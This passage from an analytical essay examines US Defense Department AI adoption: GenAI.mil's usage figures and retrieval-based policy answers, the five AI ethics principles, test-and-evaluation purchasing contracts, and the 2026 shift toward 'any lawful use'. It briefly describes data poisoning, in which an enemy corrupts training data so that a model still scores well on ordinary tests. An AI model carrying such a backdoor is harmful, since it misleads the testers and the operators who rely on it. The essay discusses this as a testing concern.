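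Some of the published figures are inconsistent. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), by an executive at Google's public sector business, equates the same 1.7 million with just over 42 percent of the "total defense population", which implies a population of about 4 million. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than the total Mazol had given two days before. The officials may be counting different things, such as people, accounts or visits. Use has grown enormously by any of these counts, but none of them measures how many people ask about policy or how often they get a correct answer.

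A chatbot does work in the form of Tame's decision aid, because a user can describe a situation and ask what the rules allow. Futurism reported that a Reddit user described a hypothetical missile strike on a boat, followed by an order to fire again at two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and asked GenAI.mil whether any of it broke department policy. The chatbot replied that the second order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it. A military source got a similar answer for the news outlet Straight Arrow News. This is impressive compared with a list of documents, but the question was easy. Killing shipwrecked survivors is a textbook example of an illegal order, and a model could answer correctly from its general training. Tame's operators needed help where the rules were obscure or contradicted each other.

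For questions like those, GenAI.mil can use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a store of documents, then gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes an answer based on them. Officials said in the department's launch announcement that this method, together with checks against Google Search, "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers. An answer can still be wrong if the right policy is missing from the store, the search picks up a version that has since been replaced, the model overlooks an exception, or a web search brings in a page with no official standing.

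GAMECHANGER shared the first two weaknesses, but its users had to open and read the documents, so they had a chance to notice the problems. A chatbot user gets a finished answer and may read no further. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* warns that the tools on GenAI.mil may give inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an earlier Marine Corps instruction more bluntly told users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". An operator who follows that advice on a hard legal question still has to find and read the policies, or call the lawyer.

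Before the move, Brookings worried that general tools lacked some of the policies and were not tuned to the department's language. Loading GAMECHANGER's documents into Gemini should reduce the first problem. The second matters less now that general models are much better at reading specialist prose. The remaining concern is whether GenAI.mil reliably gives the third answer in Tame's design, "ask a lawyer", when the rules are unclear. A decision aid is only safe if it does, and the CDAO mentions no test of this in either of its notices.

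At the conference where Mazol gave his figures, Stanley said the department was short of computing capacity and should choose models that are "fit for purpose". Many policy searches only need to find a document, which an ordinary search engine does with far less computing power than a large model.

A more basic obstacle is that the operators Tame had in mind cannot yet safely type their questions into GenAI.mil. The details of a counterterrorism mission are usually classified, and the department launched GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information only. Mazol said in September that frontier models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks as well.

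## Testing, responsible AI and commercial suppliers

Only testing can show whether a chatbot like the one on GenAI.mil sends an operator to a lawyer when the rules are unclear. DoD committed to such testing in February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI. Alka Patel, the JAIC's head of AI ethics policy, and Jane Pinelis, its head of testing, did most of the work of applying those principles. Tame, their colleague, had a fairly small part, explaining in public why the tests were hard to buy.

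### The principles and the champions

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months developing the principles, which cover office software as well as weapons. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* they are, in condensed form:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
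- Traceable: the people involved understand the technology well enough, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

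That spring the JAIC set up a department-wide Responsible AI Subcommittee, whose members came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the research agency DARPA and other bodies. Its job was to develop ethical and legal frameworks for buying and using AI and to analyze the risks of programs, according to Executive Gov (2020). Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020) reported that the center's ethics team led the department's working group on the subject.

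Patel also ran a pilot course for "Responsible AI Champions". Fifteen people from different parts of the JAIC, including Pinelis, spent nine weeks on case studies and discussions of how the principles applied to their own jobs. They were then supposed to teach their colleagues. The JAIC called the pilot a proven success and cited very positive feedback from the participants, but that feedback doesn't show that the course changed any AI system. DoD took a more practical step when it tried to write the principles into a request for proposals. This was one of its first attempts to do so, and it awarded the resulting large AI contract in May 2020, according to MeriTalk's *AI ethical principles*.

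No public record credits Tame with the principles, the subcommittee or the course. The Potomac Officers Club biography lists neither ethics nor testing among her duties.

### Why someone has to be able to buy a test

In August 2020, Pinelis said that ethical requirements were "very qualitative" and that her staff had to turn them into something "very quantifiable for each product". She did not expect DoD to use AI much beyond tedious office processes until it had worked out how to do this.

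Suppose an Army office is considering a model that finds trucks in drone video, and wants it to miss no more than one truck in a hundred. Testers try the model on 300 trucks that were not used to develop it, and it finds them all. A model that missed one truck in a hundred would find all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that this one meets the target. If it misses one truck, they need to test it on about 470 trucks for the same confidence.

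The result holds only for conditions like those in the footage. Testing in desert, snow and dusk would take at least 900 trucks in total, and somebody has to find and label each one. The testers should not rely on the seller's footage, because the seller may have trained the model on it. They also have to repeat the work when the seller updates the model.

A small Army office has no staff for labeling and testing. Unless it can order them under an existing contract, it has to either run a separate competition for them before it learns whether the model works or take the seller's word. If it takes the seller's word, the principle of reliability has no effect on what it buys.

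Even at the JAIC, people were doing much of the testing by hand in 2020, according to Nand Mulchandani, then its acting director, who said there were "not enough tools and products for testing". Pinelis said in FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance* that few of the center's programs were mature enough to have gone through every kind of test.

Tame took up the point in her March 2021 interview with Federal News Network. The JAIC was building a test framework with the Pentagon's test and evaluation office, and the work had exposed "gaps right now in the way in which we procure those services", as Edwards quoted her. She meant data labeling and evaluation. This claim is narrower and more convincing than her conference argument about culture. It concerns budgets and purchasing, which she knew well, and identifies a problem that DoD could fix without changing attitudes.

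### The contract for test services

By then the center was already trying to fix it. On 11 February 2021 it had invited bids for test services, with a ceiling of about $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It planned to sign 15 to 25 blanket purchase agreements by July, each open for orders for five years (GovConWire's *DOD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP*). These agreements set the terms in advance, so an office can order a test without starting a new competition. Any part of the US government could use them, according to the solicitation notice in SAM Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021).

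The services closely matched the needs of the invented Army office. They included building and curating data sets, trials with human users, and test harnesses, the software that runs a model through a fixed set of trials and records the results. Pinelis thought a ready contract would also help new products cross the "valley of death", the gap between developing a working technology and getting it to troops.

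The awards came about half a year late, and there were far more of them than planned. An Army contracting office signed agreements with 79 companies, 44 of them small businesses, for up to $15 million each, according to *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* (Pomerleau, 2022). The limits total almost $1.2 billion, but offices spend money only when they place orders, so the announcements can't show how much testing anyone bought. The CDAO took over the contract, and its specialists help offices write their requirements and place orders (CDAO's *TE One Pager*). Offices can place orders until January 2027, according to HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*.

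The testing framework also lasted, at least in outline. In 2020 the JAIC's staff planned to test how well a model met its requirements, fit with existing systems, worked with human users and performed in operations. The CDAO's May 2024 frameworks cover the same four areas (CDAO, 2024).

The contract did not produce agreement about the results, although the JAIC had promised that it would help establish common standards. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Navy lieutenant Courtney (2026) found that each service still decides for itself how large a sample must be, which statistical methods are acceptable and which attacks a system has to withstand. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy can adapt it for ship turbines, but Navy testers don't have to accept the Air Force's evidence or even read it.

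Some of this caution is sensible, since a model that works on an aircraft can fail on a ship. Courtney accepts that different uses need different tests and objects only to the lack of shared rules for evidence. The services also label their test data differently, so testers have to reformat it before they can begin. The result resembles the data ownership that Tame complained about. DoD can now buy tests more easily, but each service still gives little weight to another's tests.

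### The December 2020 podcast

Tame, Patel and Pinelis discussed the wider plan in the 3 December 2020 episode of the Army podcast The Convergence. The show notes summarize the discussion without attributing any point to a speaker, so they are not evidence of Tame's own views.

The panel divided the adoption of AI into two phases. In the first, AI takes over repetitive work. According to the notes from The Convergence, the technology was ready for this, but old processes and cultural barriers stood in the way. The second phase brings AI to the battlefield, which requires better data, modern IT, skilled people, suitable policies and a willingness to accept risk. This order matches Tame's later remarks about starting with logistics, and Pinelis's wish to solve the measurement problem before going further.

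Commanders can make an informed decision about "accepting risk" only if they have test results. If they know that a model misses one truck in twenty, for example, they can decide whether that is tolerable for a given mission. Without test results they are guessing, and the phrase could excuse almost anything. The notes include no limit on acceptable risk and no information about who would decide.

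The panel also asked how to make sure that "moral agents" use the tools, and concluded that having the right people in charge would become more important. This fits the first principle, but even a conscientious operator can't tell from the screen that a model was never tested in snow. Pinelis had suggested to FedScoop a few months earlier that a tool could remind users when a model was unsuited to their data.

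According to the notes, the panel also thought researchers spent too much effort on images doctored to fool a model and too little on easier attacks such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data a model learns from. Testers have to check for poisoning separately, because a poisoned model can score well on ordinary examples.

### From the 2022 strategy to "any lawful use"

Hicks reaffirmed the principles in May 2021, and in 2022 signed a strategy for carrying them out. It divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across DoD. Its rationale was that people adopt AI faster when they trust it, so testing and ethics would eventually speed up adoption. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the CDAO gives guidance while the services and agencies do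 most of the work and find the people for it. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing officials to lead the others.

Hegseth changed the emphasis in the Department of War's AI strategy memo of January 2026, which lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI itself among the blockers, which goes slightly further than the memo. Hegseth kept the term "responsible AI" but redefined it to mean models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He did not repeal or mention the five principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

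Hegseth and the 2022 strategy disagree about whether testing delays AI or makes people willing to use it. Hegseth has a point about delay, since a model can be out of date by the time it is approved. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, but Courtney found that the military services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. Shared standards and ready-made test data could also speed up many tests, but the unclassified memo has no plan to provide either. Tame's diagnosis points to this remedy, since she described a shortage of services to buy and did not complain of too much testing.

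The memo also requires new AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language, so that a company cannot use its terms of service to forbid what the law allows. That leaves the law and the department's own rules as the remaining limits, which makes it more important that those rules work. The CDAO also had 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's "objectivity", which is at least as hard to measure as reliability. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's contracting policy chief sent buyers guidance in October 2026 on President Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. The department therefore faces Pinelis's problem of turning a broad principle into a number again, this time with different principles.

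Congress, by contrast, used the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 to require a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures and principles for ethical use. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive this requirement because it is in statute.

The principles remain in force, but DoD applies them unevenly. GAO found that the CDAO had supported the work since 2022 but had trouble with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define who does what in its responsible AI forum and how often the forum meets, basics that were still missing four years after the strategy. Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always follow the guidelines closely, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects GAO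 surveyed included target-recognition software, where an unreliable model could get people killed.

### Tame and venture-backed technology

After leaving government, Tame worked on the same problem from the suppliers' side. In May 2024, as acting executive director of the Silicon Valley Defense Group, she appeared on the podcast episode "Policy as Code". According to Second Front's description, she discussed the role of venture capital in national security, how companies could take a technology from concept to use in government, and "non-dilutive" funding, such as a grant or contract, which a startup can receive without its owners giving up any shares.

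The description lists her subjects but gives little of her reasoning. The usual argument for buying commercial technology is that investors have already paid for much of the research, so DoD can get new technology sooner and more cheaply than by commissioning it. But a startup may run out of money while it waits for a military customer. Early contracts keep it in business, and help with the rules shortens the wait. Tame had a reason to find this persuasive, because her team at GAMECHANGER could not build the tool without a company.

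Under Tame, the group worked mainly on connecting companies with defense buyers and with one another. It published the 2024 edition of its NATSEC100, a ranking of venture-funded startups whose products have defense uses, with JPMorganChase as sponsor. It also set up an industry council and released a toolkit to help startups negotiate partnerships with large defense contractors, according to Silicon Valley Defense Group's *Initiatives*. The page does not specify how much of each project was Tame's idea. When she was appointed, she said she wanted to improve the country's "ability to effectively leverage emerging technology for national and global security" (Playground Global). Tame does not discuss competition with China in any of her known public statements.

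While she led the group, Tame also worked for the venture capital firm Playground Global, where her job included advising its companies on non-dilutive funding, products with both civilian and military buyers, and policy advocacy. One of those companies was PsiQuantum, her previous employer. Her firm therefore stood to gain if the government bought more from startups.

This is a reason to look for risks that a supplier's advocate might leave out, though it doesn't make her case wrong, and she had favored outside suppliers while still at the JAIC. A startup can fail and leave the military with software that nobody maintains. It can also keep the rights to data that DoD needs, a problem the Defense Innovation Board found with existing contractors. Its investors want sales, so its own performance figures are a poor substitute for an independent test.
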